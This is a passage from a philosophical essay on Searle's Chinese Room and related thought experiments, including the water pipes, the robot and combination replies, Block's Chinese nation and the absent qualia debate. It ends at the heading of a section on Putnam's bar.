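With floats in the tanks, the man has almost nothing left to do. Another mechanism could replace him entirely by reading the incoming characters and setting the first valves. The philosopher Tim Maudlin later described a computer made of water buckets that needs no operator.

The water pipes change the evidence for Searle's conclusion. In the original room, the man does everything the computer would do, and he says he understands no Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in the water-pipe case he only helps the system's causal processes along, so the conclusion rests on the intuition that waterworks don't understand things, and no longer simply on his failure to understand.

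That intuition is much older than computers. In the *Monadology*, the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz (1646–1716) asked his readers to imagine a machine that could think and feel, enlarged until they could walk into it as into a mill. They would see parts pushing one another, but nothing that explained a perception. Leibniz concluded that machines can't perceive. Searle can't accept that conclusion, because he regards brains as machines that think. If a brain were enlarged to the size of a mill, a visitor would see neurons releasing neurotransmitter and nothing that looked like understanding Chinese. A visitor to the water pipes wouldn't see anything that looked like understanding either, but that is poor evidence that there is none.

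Searle does have a reason for keeping the man. He says the Chinese Room was meant to put something that really has intentionality into the system, program it, and see whether the program adds any more. It adds none, he argues, even when the thing programmed is a conscious, intelligent man. This is a sensible test of whether running a program teaches Chinese to the one who runs it. But the AI researchers who proposed the brain simulator weren't suggesting that a computer's processor would learn Chinese, any more than a single neuron does. If they think the whole system would understand, Searle has to test the whole system, and the man's presence tends to distract from it.

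### How long it would take

The calculation below assumes that the speaker's brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses and that each passes on a signal once a second on average. One second of her brain activity then takes 10¹⁴ valve turns. A man who turns one valve a second and never rests needs 10¹⁴ seconds, and a year has about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds:

10¹⁴ ÷ (3.16 × 10⁷) ≈ 3.2 million years.

If she takes ten seconds to read a question and answer it, he takes about 32 million years.

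The inputs to this estimate are rough. Ray Kurzweil uses the same number when he imagines "a hundred trillion people" simulating a Chinese speaker's brain, but Copeland allows for as many as 10¹⁵ connections, which would make the simulation ten times slower. Some neurons are nearly silent and others fire dozens of times a second, so an average of once a second could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. With 10¹⁴ synapses, simulating one second of brain activity could therefore take from about 320,000 years to 32 million years. If each neuron had a single tap that fed all its outgoing pipes, the man would need one turn per firing instead of one per synapse, which would take roughly 3,200 years for about 10¹¹ neurons.

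By any of these estimates, he would be too slow to hold a conversation. Philosophers disagree about whether such slowness would prevent the system from understanding. Dennett holds that speed is essential to intelligence, because a creature that can't work out what is happening around it in time to respond is not intelligent in practice. Maudlin thinks that extreme slowness doesn't rule out thought or consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports Maudlin by arguing that if we met extraterrestrials who processed information a thousand times faster than we do, we wouldn't conclude that we had never understood our own languages. This seems right about understanding, though it may not be right about quick-wittedness.

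The question of speed also helps Searle's argument. A program specifies which step comes next but usually not how long it should take. Anyone who says that the pipes fail to understand only because they are slow has added a condition that isn't in the program, and has given up the claim that the program alone is sufficient for understanding.

The numbers give us more reason to doubt the example. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that Searle has slowed the computations down until we no longer think of them as understanding, just as electromagnetic waves from a magnet waved by hand are too slow for us to see as light. It is even harder to accept that the man could run the whole system in his imagination, because he would have to keep track of the strength of every synapse in a brain about as complicated as his own and still have enough of his own brain left over to be himself. Searle grants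 him a "super memory" and a "super intelligence" when he memorizes the rulebook, and he would need both here. Damper reports the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's complaint that Searle invites us to identify with a non-human whom he passes off as a human.

The philosopher John Preston replies that such limits are irrelevant in principle. Damper answers that Searle claims to know what it would be like to be this man, which nobody could know, just as we don't know what it is like to be a bat. Damper overstates the problem a little. Having more memory and speed wouldn't obviously let anyone know what a Chinese word means, so it remains plausible that the man himself would understand nothing. It is much harder to say what else might be going on in a head that could hold a second brain.

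## The combination reply

The combination reply joins the systems, robot and brain simulator replies. Its supporters, whom Searle places at Berkeley and Stanford, admit that each reply may fail to refute him on its own, but they think the three together are decisive. They imagine a robot with a brain-shaped computer in its skull. The computer is programmed with all the synapses of a human brain, and the robot behaves indistinguishably from a person. They argue that if we think of all this as one system, and not just as a computer with inputs and outputs, we surely have to say that it has intentionality.

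According to the robot reply, which Searle attributes to Yale, a computer would understand if it controlled a robot that saw through a camera, walked about, hammered nails and ate. Its supporters usually hold that a word like "hamburger" gets its meaning from causal connections with hamburgers, and that a computer shut in a room has no such connections.

Searle answers by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out drive the motors in the robot's arms and legs. He doesn't know this, and he still understands nothing except the rules. He adds that anyone who makes the robot reply tacitly gives up the idea that thinking is only a matter of manipulating symbols, since the reply also requires causal relations with the outside world.

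For supporters of the brain simulator reply, the robot supplies the senses that a simulated brain lacks and helps answer Fodor's complaint about missing connections with the world.

### Searle's concession

Searle begins by conceding that it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to accept that the robot had intentionality, as long as we knew nothing more about it. He is saying that we would be justified in believing it had a mind, not merely predicting that it would fool us.

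He then argues that we would attribute intentionality to the robot based only on its appearance and behaviour. If it behaved like a person over a large enough range of situations, we would not first check whether its computer copied a brain. We would suppose that something so much like us must have mental states that cause its behaviour, and an inner mechanism able to produce those states. The program plays no part in this reasoning, so our willingness to credit the robot with a mind does not support strong AI's claim that having intentionality consists in running the right program.

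Finally, Searle argues that we would stop attributing a mind to the robot if we could account for its behaviour without assuming that it had one, "especially if we knew it had a formal program". If we learned that a man inside was matching symbols from the sensors with symbols for the motors, we would regard the robot as "an ingenious mechanical dummy". The man doesn't see what comes into the robot's eyes, intend to move its arm or understand what people say to it, and Searle concludes that neither the robot nor the whole system does.

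The claim that only appearance and behaviour give us reason to think the robot has a mind goes a little too far. Even if the robot behaved perfectly, an actor in the next room might be steering it by radio. If we opened its skull and found a working simulation of a brain instead, we could rule out the actor. We wouldn't need this evidence to start believing in the robot's mind, but it would give us more reason to credit the robot itself with a mind than its behaviour alone had.

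### Apes and dogs

Searle contrasts the robot with apes, monkeys and dogs, to which he says we attribute intentionality for two reasons. We can't make sense of what a dog does without supposing that it has mental states, and we can see that it is made of similar stuff to us, with eyes, a nose and skin. We therefore assume that mental states lie behind its behaviour and that mechanisms like ours produce them. We would assume the same about the robot until we learned that its behaviour came from a formal program and that the causal properties of its material were irrelevant.

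Being made of material similar to ours isn't enough for a mind. A dog's liver is similar to ours, and Searle thinks it absurd to say that a liver understands anything. Nor does different material rule out a mind, since he allows that Martians might have intentionality with brains made of something else. If a Martian learned Chinese and talked to us about its journey, we would presumably think it understood the language before any biologist had examined it, and learning that its chemistry was unfamiliar probably wouldn't change our minds. So Searle can't reject the attribution to the robot just because its material is unfamiliar, and he has to rely on its program. The section "What Searle means by causal powers" covers the appeal to similar material.

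### Explaining a person neuron by neuron

Searle's answer depends on the general principle that we lose our reason for attributing a mind to something once we can explain its behaviour without assuming that it has one. We can test this principle on the Chinese speaker. Someone asks her whether the man in the story ate his hamburger, and she writes that he didn't. Suppose that neuroscience is complete, and a scientist can explain every movement of her hand without referring to beliefs or hamburgers. Light from the page made certain cells in her eyes fire, neurons A and C then made N fire, and so on through billions of steps to the muscles of her fingers.

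According to the principle, we should now have no reason to think she understood the question. Nobody would accept this, least of all Searle, who thinks her neurons produce her understanding. The principle also creates a problem for his example of the dog. If a neural explanation removed the need to mention what the dog wants, our only remaining reason to attribute mental states to it would be that it is made of material similar to ours, and so is the liver.

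Searle's best defence is that the neural explanation gives us no reason to deny that she has a mind. He compares understanding to the liquidity of water, and nobody thinks that explaining how water flows shows that it isn't liquid. The neural explanation likewise describes the mechanism that produces her understanding. This is a good answer, but his opponents can use it too, because they think that the robot's program describes the mechanism that produces the robot's understanding. Whether an explanation gives us reason to deny that there is a mind or shows how one works depends on whether the mechanism can produce a mind, which is what they and Searle disagree about.

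One possible difference between the robot and the speaker is that each of us knows from our own case that a brain can produce a mind, while nobody seems to know this about a program. But our own case doesn't tell us what about the brain matters. It might be the chemistry, or the organization, which a good simulation might share. We also can't rely on the difficulty of imagining how a robot could think. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who agrees with Searle about a good deal, replied that he couldn't imagine how a lump of neurons could think either.

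The difference Searle himself relies on is that a man can carry out a program without understanding what the program is supposed to understand. If this shows that no program produces understanding, an explanation in terms of the program does leave the robot without a mind. But then the argument rests entirely on the original thought experiment. Someone who proposed the combination because they doubted that the experiment refuted strong AI would have no new reason to concede.

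One could also argue that we can't explain the robot's behaviour without attributing a mind to it. Georges Rey defended a combination of the systems and robot replies in *What's really going on in Searle's “Chinese room”* (1986). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later sketched "a modest mind", a computational system that perceives, draws inferences, makes decisions based on its goals and processes natural language. He argued that to explain its behaviour, we would need to make the same attributions as we do for an ordinary Chinese speaker.

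Suppose someone tells the robot that there is a hamburger in the kitchen, and it walks there. A calculation of every simulated firing could predict where each foot would land, but we couldn't learn from it what this walk has in common with the one the robot would have taken if it had read the same news in a note. We can easily explain the similarity by saying that in both cases the robot believes there is a hamburger in the kitchen. Searle could reply that an attribution can be useful without being literally true. We say that an automatic door "knows" when to open because of its photoelectric cell, and he regards such talk as a metaphor that comes naturally because tools are extensions of our own purposes. But we can explain the door completely in a sentence about its photoelectric cell. Explaining the robot that way is much harder, so Rey has a better case for attributing beliefs to the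 robot than anyone has for attributing knowledge to the door, though this doesn't prove that the robot's beliefs are real.

### Evidence for a mind and what a mind consists in

Searle's concession is consistent with his answer to the other minds reply, where he distinguishes how we know that people have mental states from what we attribute to them. Fluent conversation and natural movement can be excellent evidence of a mind even if having a mind consists in something else, just as smoke is good evidence of fire.

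The concession also brings Searle close to Turing. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Turing claimed only that we would be warranted in attributing thought to a machine that passed his test, and offered no theory of what thought is. Searle accepts something similar for a robot whose workings we don't know. But Turing thought the attribution would still be warranted after the interviewer learned which participant was the computer, while Searle thinks this discovery can take the warrant away.

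The rest of Searle's answer is less careful. He says that once we know about the man and his rules, we no longer have any reason to attribute intentionality to the robot. He then says that "the only real locus of intentionality is the man", which doesn't follow. I might believe that a fox visited my garden last night because a neighbour said so. If I find out that she made it up, I lose my reason for believing it, but a fox may still have come. Searle does say that he has already given his reasons for denying intentionality to the whole system. Those reasons are the right kind because they concern what understanding requires, but they come from his answers to the earlier replies.

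We might not even withdraw the attribution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the case of someone who discovers after years of marriage that their spouse is an android. In some science fiction stories, a character is horrified when the beloved's face peels away to reveal a machine. But Steven Pinker mentions an episode of *The Twilight Zone* in which the hero knows from the start that his companion is an android and falls in love with her anyway. The hero could be making a mistake. Still, if Searle means only that people would stop believing in the robot's mind, he may be wrong about some of them. To show that they should stop, he needs an argument that a program can't produce a mind.

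### Can three replies succeed together?

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sums up Searle's response as "zero times three is naught", meaning that three replies with no force individually have none when combined. This would be right if the replies were separate pieces of evidence for the same conclusion and each piece were worthless. But three things can each be insufficient for a result and still produce it together, as fuel, oxygen and heat do when they produce a fire.

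The combination reply is more like the fire, because each reply in it answers an objection to another. A robot that ran only Schank's restaurant program would have a camera and legs but almost nothing in between that resembled a person's thinking, and the simulated brain fills that gap. A simulated brain in a box would have no contact with hamburgers, and the robot's body provides it. According to the systems reply, understanding belongs to the whole robot, so one part's failure to understand doesn't matter. Searle therefore can't refute the combination just by pointing out that he has refuted its parts, though this doesn't show that the whole robot understands.

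If the robot understands only because its camera and limbs connect it with the world, running the program isn't sufficient for understanding, and strong AI as Searle first defined it is false. The philosopher Tim Crane accepts this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he agrees with Searle that thinking can't be simply symbol manipulation, but suggests that meaning might begin to arise if the outside world affected the room. A firmer supporter of strong AI could point out that Searle, in answering the combination reply, describes the thesis as being about a program "with the right input and output". That phrase could include light from real hamburgers and movements of real hands, in which case the robot's body is already part of the thesis. But if it means only the right symbols going in and out, adding the body changes the position.

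### The man in the robot again

Searle imagines a man inside the robot following "a bunch of rules". He does not describe these rules as simulating a brain, so the case as it stands answers only the robot reply. It could easily be repaired by having the camera's signals set the first valves in a system of water pipes, or by having the man work out whether each neuron fires and send the results to the motors. The man would still not know what the robot was looking at.

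The repaired case is too slow, though, since the man needs at least thousands of years for each second of brain activity. He could still answer a written question eventually, but if someone threw the robot a ball, its hand would go up long after the ball had landed. The combination reply is about a robot that behaves just like a person, and this one would appear motionless. Searle has to give the man superhuman speed for the two cases to match.

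Even then, as with the pipes, the man's ignorance doesn't settle whether the whole system understands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests asking the robot in Chinese what it sees. It might answer that it sees an old friend, but if we telephoned the man and asked him in English, he would complain about seeing the same four walls. If the robot went on a rampage through Tokyo, we wouldn't charge the man with murder. Searle's word "dummy" is a little misleading if it brings to mind a ventriloquist's dummy, because the robot's remarks don't express the thoughts of the man inside. Fodor objected in 1980 that Searle had shown at most that a little man in the head is the wrong kind of causal link between a robot and the world, not that every other kind would fail.

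Searle usually replies next by putting the whole system inside the man, but this is much harder to do with a robot. The man can memorize the program and imagine all the firings, but the camera, the arms and the hamburger on the table stay outside his head, and an imagined hamburger is no substitute for one that the robot can see and pick up. Searle could strap the camera to the man's chest and let the program move the man's own arms. But Crane thinks that someone who had memorized the rules and started acting among Chinese people would soon realize what the symbols meant. Crane may be too optimistic about a man who handles only neuron firings, since these look nothing like words, but Searle would still have to make sure that the man never noticed what his own hands were doing.

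## Block's Chinese nation

In each of Searle's cases, one man does all the work. Other authors had already divided such work among many people, each doing so little that nobody would expect any one of them to think or feel what the whole system is supposed to. Block's Chinese nation is the best known of these cases, but it wasn't the first.

### A stadium and a robot run by offices

In 1961, the Soviet physicist Anatoly Mickevich published a story called "The Game" under the pen name A. Dneprov. An English translation appears in hardproblem.ru's *A Russian Chinese Room story antedating Searle’s 1980 discussion* (2018). In the story, 1,400 delegates to a congress of young mathematicians gather in a stadium for what a Professor Zarubin calls a "purely mathematical game". They sit in lines and pass binary numbers to one another according to rules that mean nothing to them. The narrator has to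 pass on only the first four digits of a number, so 111010 becomes 1110. The game lasts about four hours, and a bored student from Saratov leaves early.

The next day Zarubin tells the delegates that they had acted as the parts of a Ural, a Soviet computer. The Georgians were its memory, the Ukrainians had the grammatical rules and the Russians had the dictionary. They had translated a sentence from Portuguese, which none of them knew, as "The greatest goals are achieved through minor but continuous ekkedt." The last word should have been "effort", and the narrator immediately thinks of the girl from Saratov.

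One delegate objects that the delegates had only been acting like switches or neurons, and that nobody thinks a single neuron has thoughts. This is the systems reply, 19 years before Searle's paper. Zarubin answers that the air must then have been full of "machine superthoughts" that none of them could conceive of, and the objector sits down. This makes the idea sound silly but doesn't refute it. The whole system could have understood Portuguese even though the delegates didn't, just as the room could understand Chinese even though Searle's man doesn't. Zarubin could have made a better case from the program, which had a dictionary and some grammar but apparently nothing about goals or effort, so a functionalist could say that it understands nothing, as with Schank's program.

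Philosophers in the West seem to have arrived at similar cases independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Dennett's account of a colloquium that Lawrence Davis gave at MIT in 1974. Davis took a functionalist theory of pain and imagined a system that satisfied it using offices and telephone lines instead of nerve fibres, perhaps a giant robot with an army of people inside. If the theory is true, the robot is in pain whenever the offices are related in the way the theory specifies. The pain would be as real as ours, even though the people in the offices are only doing their jobs and may not care how the robot feels.

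### The body with little men in its head

Block presents two cases in "Troubles with Functionalism", and both depend on a machine table. He illustrates such tables with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents and accepts nickels, worth five cents, and dimes, worth ten:

| Input | In state S1 | In state S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel | No output; go to S2 | Coke; go to S1 |
| Dime | Coke; stay in S1 | Coke and a nickel; go to S1 |

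The table has four squares, so four people could do the machine's work, with a card on the wall to show the current state. Suppose the card says S1 and a nickel comes in. The person responsible for the top left square changes the card to S2, and the other three do nothing. If a dime comes in next, the person responsible for the bottom right square hands out a Coke and a nickel and changes the card back to S1.

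In Block's first case, a body looks like yours from the outside but has a hollow head. Nerves from the sense organs turn on lights inside the head, and buttons there activate the nerves that move the muscles. A group of little men watch the lights and a card with a letter on it. Each is responsible for one square of an enormous machine table that describes you. For example, one man's only job is to press button 191 and change the card to M when the card shows G and light 17 comes on. None of the men needs much intelligence, but together they make the body respond as you would to any input. Block calls this a homunculi-headed robot, after the Latin word for little men.

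Block intends the second case to be closer to something physically possible. He supposes that the government of China converts to functionalism and agrees to realize a human mind for an hour. Each of the country's billion people takes over the job of one little man, using a two-way radio that connects them to the right other people and to the artificial body. Satellites visible from all over China display the letter that used to be on the card. The nation serves as an external brain for the body. Block sees nothing absurd about controlling a body by radio, and imagines a future in which people send their brains away for cleaning while they go about their business.

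Block argues that a system could have your functional organization for only an hour, even though that organization seems to include how you would react to a week of reading nothing but the *Reader's Digest*. His reason is that a machine table specifies what the system would do in each state if it received each input, and all of this can be true of the nation during the hour, or even for an instant. Like Maudlin, he doesn't think slowness rules out a mind, and he adds that his argument requires only that a faster version be possible in principle.

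Block says perhaps a billion people would be enough, which is almost certainly far too few. He takes the inputs to be impulses in the nerves from the sense organs. If there were only 30 nerve fibres and each either fired or didn't, there would be 2³⁰ possible patterns, or about 1.07 billion. The table needs a square for each pattern in each state, so a billion people with one square each couldn't cover even one state. Block also can't leave out the squares that won't come up during the hour, because the table has to be true of what the system would have done with other inputs. He could solve this by giving each citizen a thick book of squares to look after, so it isn't a serious problem for his argument, but the citizens' work would then be more like that of the man in Searle's room.

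### Squares of a table or neurons?

Block's citizens stand for squares of a machine table, though many retellings have them stand for neurons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for instance, Block has the population of China carry out the functions of neurons. In its version, each citizen has a list of telephone numbers. Some citizens start by calling everyone on their lists, and anyone whose phone rings then calls everyone on theirs. They don't need to say anything, because only the pattern of calls matters, and it is supposed to match the pattern of activity among someone's neurons when that person is in pain, for example.

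This version needs a small correction, because a citizen who made calls whenever the phone rang would respond to a call from B alone, whereas neuron N from the earlier examples would not fire. To stand in for N, the citizen has to count a call from A as 1, a call from B as 2 and a call from C as 3, and make calls only when those received within a short time add up to at least 4. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, so each of the billion citizens would also have to stand in for about a hundred of them.

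Even after this repair, the two versions work differently. In Block's nation, the letter in the sky shows the state of the entire mind, and only the citizen responsible for that letter and the current input acts. In the telephone version, huge numbers of people make calls at the same time, no single display shows the state of the mind, and a pain would be some pattern in who is calling whom.

The difference also affects how a functionalist can reply. A table that correctly describes what you would do needn't describe how your brain does it. Block says that our neurophysiology doesn't apply to his homunculi-headed systems, and that our psychology needn't apply to them either. A functionalist could therefore say that Block's nation has no mind because its inner workings are too unlike ours. This is much harder to say about the telephone version, which copies the connections between neurons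 one by one. That version is closer to Searle's water pipes and tests the brain simulator reply more directly. But someone who finds the reply convincing may be less inclined to doubt that the telephone system has a mind, because it is so much like a brain.

### The absent qualia argument

Block's immediate target is machine functionalism, the simple version of functionalism on which each mental state is a state in a machine table. Let Q be a state with a particular felt quality, such as that of a headache, and let S be the table state with which the theory identifies it. If the doubt about the nation is correct, the argument goes like this:

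1. If machine functionalism is true, Q and S are the same state, so anything in S is also in Q.
2. A homunculi-headed system can be in S.
3. There is nothing it is like to be a homunculi-headed system, so it is never in Q.
4. Therefore Q and S are different states, and machine functionalism is false.

Step 2 is true by design, since the system has the same machine table as you. Step 3 allows the citizens to have feelings of their own. One of them may well have a headache during the hour, but her headache would not be the nation's.

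For step 3, Block claims only that there is a "prima facie doubt" whether the system has any mental states, especially qualia. Such a doubt seems reasonable at first sight, but further argument might remove it. Since machine functionalism says that Q and S are the same, a doubt about whether something in S is also in Q is a doubt about the theory. Block therefore draws only a prima facie doubt about machine functionalism from the case by itself.

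If the doubt is right, functionalism implies that some things without minds have them, a mistake Block calls liberalism. He calls the opposite mistake, denying minds to things that have them, chauvinism. For example, identifying pain with a state of the human brain rules out pain in any creature that feels it without having a brain. Block argues more broadly that no version of functionalism avoids both mistakes.

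### What Block adds to the doubt

Block admits that intuitions about which things have minds are especially suspect, and that a brain doesn't look like a promising place for feelings either. But we know from our own case that brains can have qualia, and we don't know this about systems run by little men.

A functionalist might say that pain best explains the robot's screams and winces. Block answers that a better explanation is that someone designed the robot to mimic us. This removes one reason to believe that the robot is in pain, but it gives us no reason to deny it. An artificial heart, for example, is designed to mimic a real one, and it still pumps blood.

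The main addition is a principle about when to reject a theory. Block says we shouldn't accept a doctrine if it has an absurd consequence that we have no independent reason to believe, nobody can explain the absurdity away, and there is no good reason to believe the doctrine. He thinks all three conditions hold for the version of functionalism that takes its causal roles from common sense. To reject it on this basis, he has to show that the arguments for it are bad.

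One of these arguments relies on definitions. Suppose common sense says that skin damage causes pain, that pain makes people worry and say "ouch", and that worry wrinkles the brow. A functionalist removes the words "pain" and "worry", and defines being in pain as being in the first of two states with these causes and effects. Block points out that someone could easily build a machine with artificial skin, a brow and a tape-recorded "ouch" that met this definition without feeling anything. Functionalists would say that the real definition needs many more of these common-sense claims. Block replies that even if we could define every mental term by using the others, it wouldn't follow that we could remove all of them. Someone can accept that pain is the cause of worry without accepting that pain is simply the cause of *something*.

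Common sense also includes no platitudes about some sensations. Wine drinkers recognize the taste of tannin immediately, but most people know nothing about its causes or effects. If no platitudes distinguish two different sensations, they count as the same sensation under a definition based on platitudes.

Another argument for functionalism is that it is the best available solution to the mind-body problem. Block thinks that this counts for little unless the theory is at least minimally adequate, and that nothing guarantees that the problem has a solution. This is a weaker part of his case. Functionalism offers an account of what human pain and octopus pain have in common, and someone who finds that account plausible has some reason to believe the theory. For that person, the Chinese nation is an unwelcome consequence to be weighed against the theory's merits, and Block's principle doesn't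 require giving up functionalism.

### Functionalism based on scientific psychology

Psychofunctionalism is Block's name for the version of functionalism that takes its causal roles from scientific psychology instead of common sense. To test it, he redesigns the homunculi-headed system so that every psychological theory true of you is also true of the system. For instance, one little man might retrieve items from a list while another checks whether they match something else.

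Block accepts that there is now an independent reason to think the system has a mind. Suppose psychologists find that to remember something is to have stored a sentence-like object that expresses it. If a little man has stored such an object, we have a reason to say that the system remembers. The same goes for its beliefs and desires. But this reasoning extends to qualia only if having them is just processing information in a certain way, which Block considers controversial at best.

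He supports the distinction with a pair of identical twins. At birth, one receives lenses that make red things look the way green things look to the other. They grow up normally, and at 21 they have the same functional organization. It seems that grass could still look to one twin the way fire hydrants look to the other. Block can't find anything comparable for beliefs. If one person believes that it is raining and that the shops are open, and another believes neither, they would act differently in some possible situation. Beliefs therefore seem to depend on functional organization in a way that qualia don't. A functionalist could object that the twins must differ functionally somewhere, perhaps in how colours affect their moods, but Block needs only the possibility that they don't.

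The absent qualia argument is therefore weaker against Psychofunctionalism. It does little to challenge the theory of belief, but raises a doubt about whether psychology covers qualia at all. Block (1980), in *Are Absent Qualia Impossible?*, suggests that the relevant science may be physiology. A functionalist could then take the causal roles from physiology, but Block thinks this would be far too chauvinistic, presumably because it would exclude creatures without anything like our nerves. The telephone version of the nation tests this position better than his own version, since it copies what neurons do to one another. Block is still interested in the question, and his website lists a 2026 paper called "Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?"

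### Shoemaker on pain that feels like nothing

In a 1975 paper called "Functionalism and Qualia", the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker had argued that absent qualia are impossible. He accepted that two people with the same functional organization might have inverted qualia, and thought functionalism could allow for this. But he denied that a state could do everything that pain does and have no felt quality at all. As Block sets it out, the argument has three premises:

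1. If absent qualia are possible, the felt quality of pain is independent of pain's causal powers.
2. If a feature of a mental state is independent of the state's causal powers, we can't know about that feature.
3. We do know about the felt quality of pain.
4. Therefore absent qualia are not possible.

The second premise comes from a causal theory of knowledge. If the felt quality of my headache had no effects, it would not affect what I believed about my headache, so my belief that it hurts could hardly count as knowledge.

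Block accepts that we know how our pains feel and doesn't object to a reasonable causal theory of knowledge, but he rejects the first premise. Even if a homunculi-headed robot could have a state that is functionally identical to pain but feels like nothing, which Block calls "ersatz pain", the felt quality of *our* pain could still have an effect. He compares that quality to the fluid in a hydraulic computer. An electrical computer could have the same functional organization without any fluid, but the hydraulic computer would still stop working if someone drained it.

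According to Block, Shoemaker assumes that anyone who believes in absent qualia must think qualia are like the colour of the wires inside a sealed computer. The wires could be any colour, and nobody outside could tell. Block thinks qualia could instead be like the fluid. Our pains would have their effects because of how they feel, while ersatz pains would have the same effects because of something else.

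The phrase "independent of pain's causal powers" therefore has two readings. On the first reading, pain itself could lose its felt quality and still have the same effects. The possibility of ersatz pain doesn't show this, so the first premise is false. On the second reading, some state other than pain could have the same effects without the felt quality. The first premise is then trivially true, but the second premise becomes the claim that we can't know about the felt quality of pain if ersatz pain is possible. Anyone who believes in absent qualia would reject that claim, and Shoemaker has given them no reason to accept it.

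But the robot with ersatz pain would insist just as sincerely that it knew how its headache felt, so how do I know that my own pain isn't ersatz? Block could say that knowledge doesn't usually require us to rule out every perfect imitation. I can know that I am drinking coffee even if a chemist could make something that tasted exactly the same. But many people who think we know our own pains far more securely than we know what is in a cup will be less comfortable with this answer. Shoemaker replied to Block in *Absent Qualia Are Impossible*, arguing that the dispute raises issues far beyond whether his original argument succeeds.

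### Why Block did not accept the Chinese Room

In his 1980 article, Block replaces the billion citizens with one little man. The whole machine table is on the wall of the hollow head, and the man records the current state on a blackboard. For example, if the state is 1,975, he looks at the lights, finds the matching square in the table, presses the buttons specified there, and changes the number to 7,651. An interrogator talks to you and to the robot over a two-way television link and gets the same answers from both. The man doesn't need to know English or even that a conversation is taking place. Block notes that Searle uses a similar example in an unpublished paper.

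The number of people matters more to Searle than to Block, but it isn't what separates their arguments. Searle needs one man who does all the work, because his evidence is that this man still understands no Chinese. Nobody in the Chinese nation does enough for their ignorance to be equally strong evidence. Block doesn't rely on anyone's report, since his doubt is about the system as a whole.

The two also argue about different things. PhilPapers describes the Chinese Room as closely related to the absent qualia argument but aimed at intentionality rather than felt experience. The contrast isn't perfectly sharp, because Block says the robot with one little man seems to lack thoughts as much as qualia. But he adds that the example shouldn't convince anyone that absent qualia or absent thoughts are possible, because such intuitions "are easy to manipulate".

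Block's commentary on Searle, published the same year with the Chinese Room paper, is titled "What Intuitions about Homunculi Do Not Show", according to Philosophie.ch. Although Block invented the Chinese nation, this warning about intuitions fits what he wrote in 1978. He said then that intuitions give way to well-supported theories, as the intuition that the earth stands still did after Copernicus, so he tried to support his own intuition with an argument against the reasons for believing functionalism.

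Block's treatment of Psychofunctionalism also gives him a reason to resist Searle's conclusion. Suppose a program made every psychological theory that is true of a Chinese speaker also true of the room. Block's reasoning would then give us grounds to credit the room with her beliefs, whatever the man inside said about his Chinese. We might still doubt that the room had conscious experiences. Searle could reply that the room only simulates the processes these theories describe, so the theories are not literally true of it. But he would then need to show that the processes are merely simulated, and the man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't show that.

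## Whether a mind could be made of people

If the Chinese nation had a mind, it would be separate from the minds of its citizens, and the nation could have a headache while every citizen felt fine. Many people immediately find this absurd because the nation is only a crowd. But the idea hardly seems absurd in another case, which Block himself describes, where something made of thinking beings has a mind of its own.

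### People smaller than electrons

Block imagines a part of the universe where matter is infinitely divisible and some humanlike creatures are much smaller than our elementary particles. They discover our kind of matter and decide to spend a few hundred years imitating it. They build spaceships the size of electrons and protons, and fly them so that each ship behaves exactly like the particle it replaces. In bulk, the ships have the chemical and physical properties of elements such as carbon and oxygen. Unaware of this, you found a colony there, grow food and breathe the air. Your body constantly exchanges molecules with its surroundings, so after a few years you are made mainly of ships with crews.

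Block thinks you would feel pain and think just as before. Your synapses would work the same way, and as far as anyone knows, a change that preserves their electrochemistry doesn't affect the mind. If he is right, something can have a mind even though its matter contains other minds and depends on their work.

This rules out a natural explanation of our reaction to the little men in the hollow head, that they have too much mental life of their own. They might be bored or excited, or might reorganize the work to get more time off, but the crews of the ships could be just as bored.

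Block thinks the important difference is what the small minds contribute to the whole. When ships replace your electrons, only your microphysics changes, and no psychologist or neurologist could find anything unusual about you. But the nation needn't share your neurophysiology or even your psychology. Block suspects that our intuitions partly follow a reasonable view that our minds depend on our particular psychology or neurophysiology. We shouldn't assume that something with neither has a mind just because its designers made it to mimic us.

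Block considers other differences between the two cases and finds them less important. For example, the little men are trying to copy your functional organization, while the crews know nothing about it. But Block thinks our reaction would hardly change if the crews had the same aim and pursued it by imitating particles. He also thinks it matters little that the change is gradual and happens to you, and suggests imagining instead that your spouse has been made of such ships since birth.

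Block's explanation gives us a reason to doubt that a crowd working through a machine table has a mind, but little reason to doubt that a crowd organized like a brain has one. In a note, Block considers a device in which a billion little men each simulate one of your neurons, and says that intuition "seems to founder" on it. The telephone version of the Chinese nation is a system of this kind, and so is the patient in Cuda (1985) whose neurons are replaced with homunculi over a series of operations.

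### What the neurons would think

Block also asks what he should say if X-rays showed that his own head was full of trained fleas, each responsible for one square of his machine table. He can't decide whether he would still know that he had qualia. If not, his own qualia would be as doubtful as the nation's. If so, a head full of fleas can have qualia, but only because the example assumes that his does. He compares the question to asking someone who doubts that God exists what they would say if they turned out to be God.

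He is right that an imagined discovery isn't evidence. Still, it is much easier to doubt that a homunculi-headed system has qualia when the system is someone else. Few people who saw such an X-ray of their own heads would begin to doubt that their toothaches had hurt.

In *Thought and thought experiments*, Cole (1984) imagines that each of his neurons is conscious. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the case, each neuron is fully aware of being doused with neurotransmitters by its neighbours, firing, and squirting neurotransmitters at others. Cole argues that the neurons would find it implausible that their joint activity produced a further consciousness, or an understanding of English that none of them had. They would be wrong, because Cole understands English. Even if all his neurons thought only in Chinese, he would still understand English and no Chinese.

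A citizen of the Chinese nation who insisted that there was nobody there except the citizens would be in the same position as one of Cole's neurons. She would say this whether or not the nation had a mind, so we can't learn much from her saying it. Our own reaction may be no better as evidence, since we usually picture the nation as she sees it, as people with radios. However, Cole's example gives no positive reason to credit the nation with a mind, because it starts with a brain that we already know has one.

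### Putnam's bar

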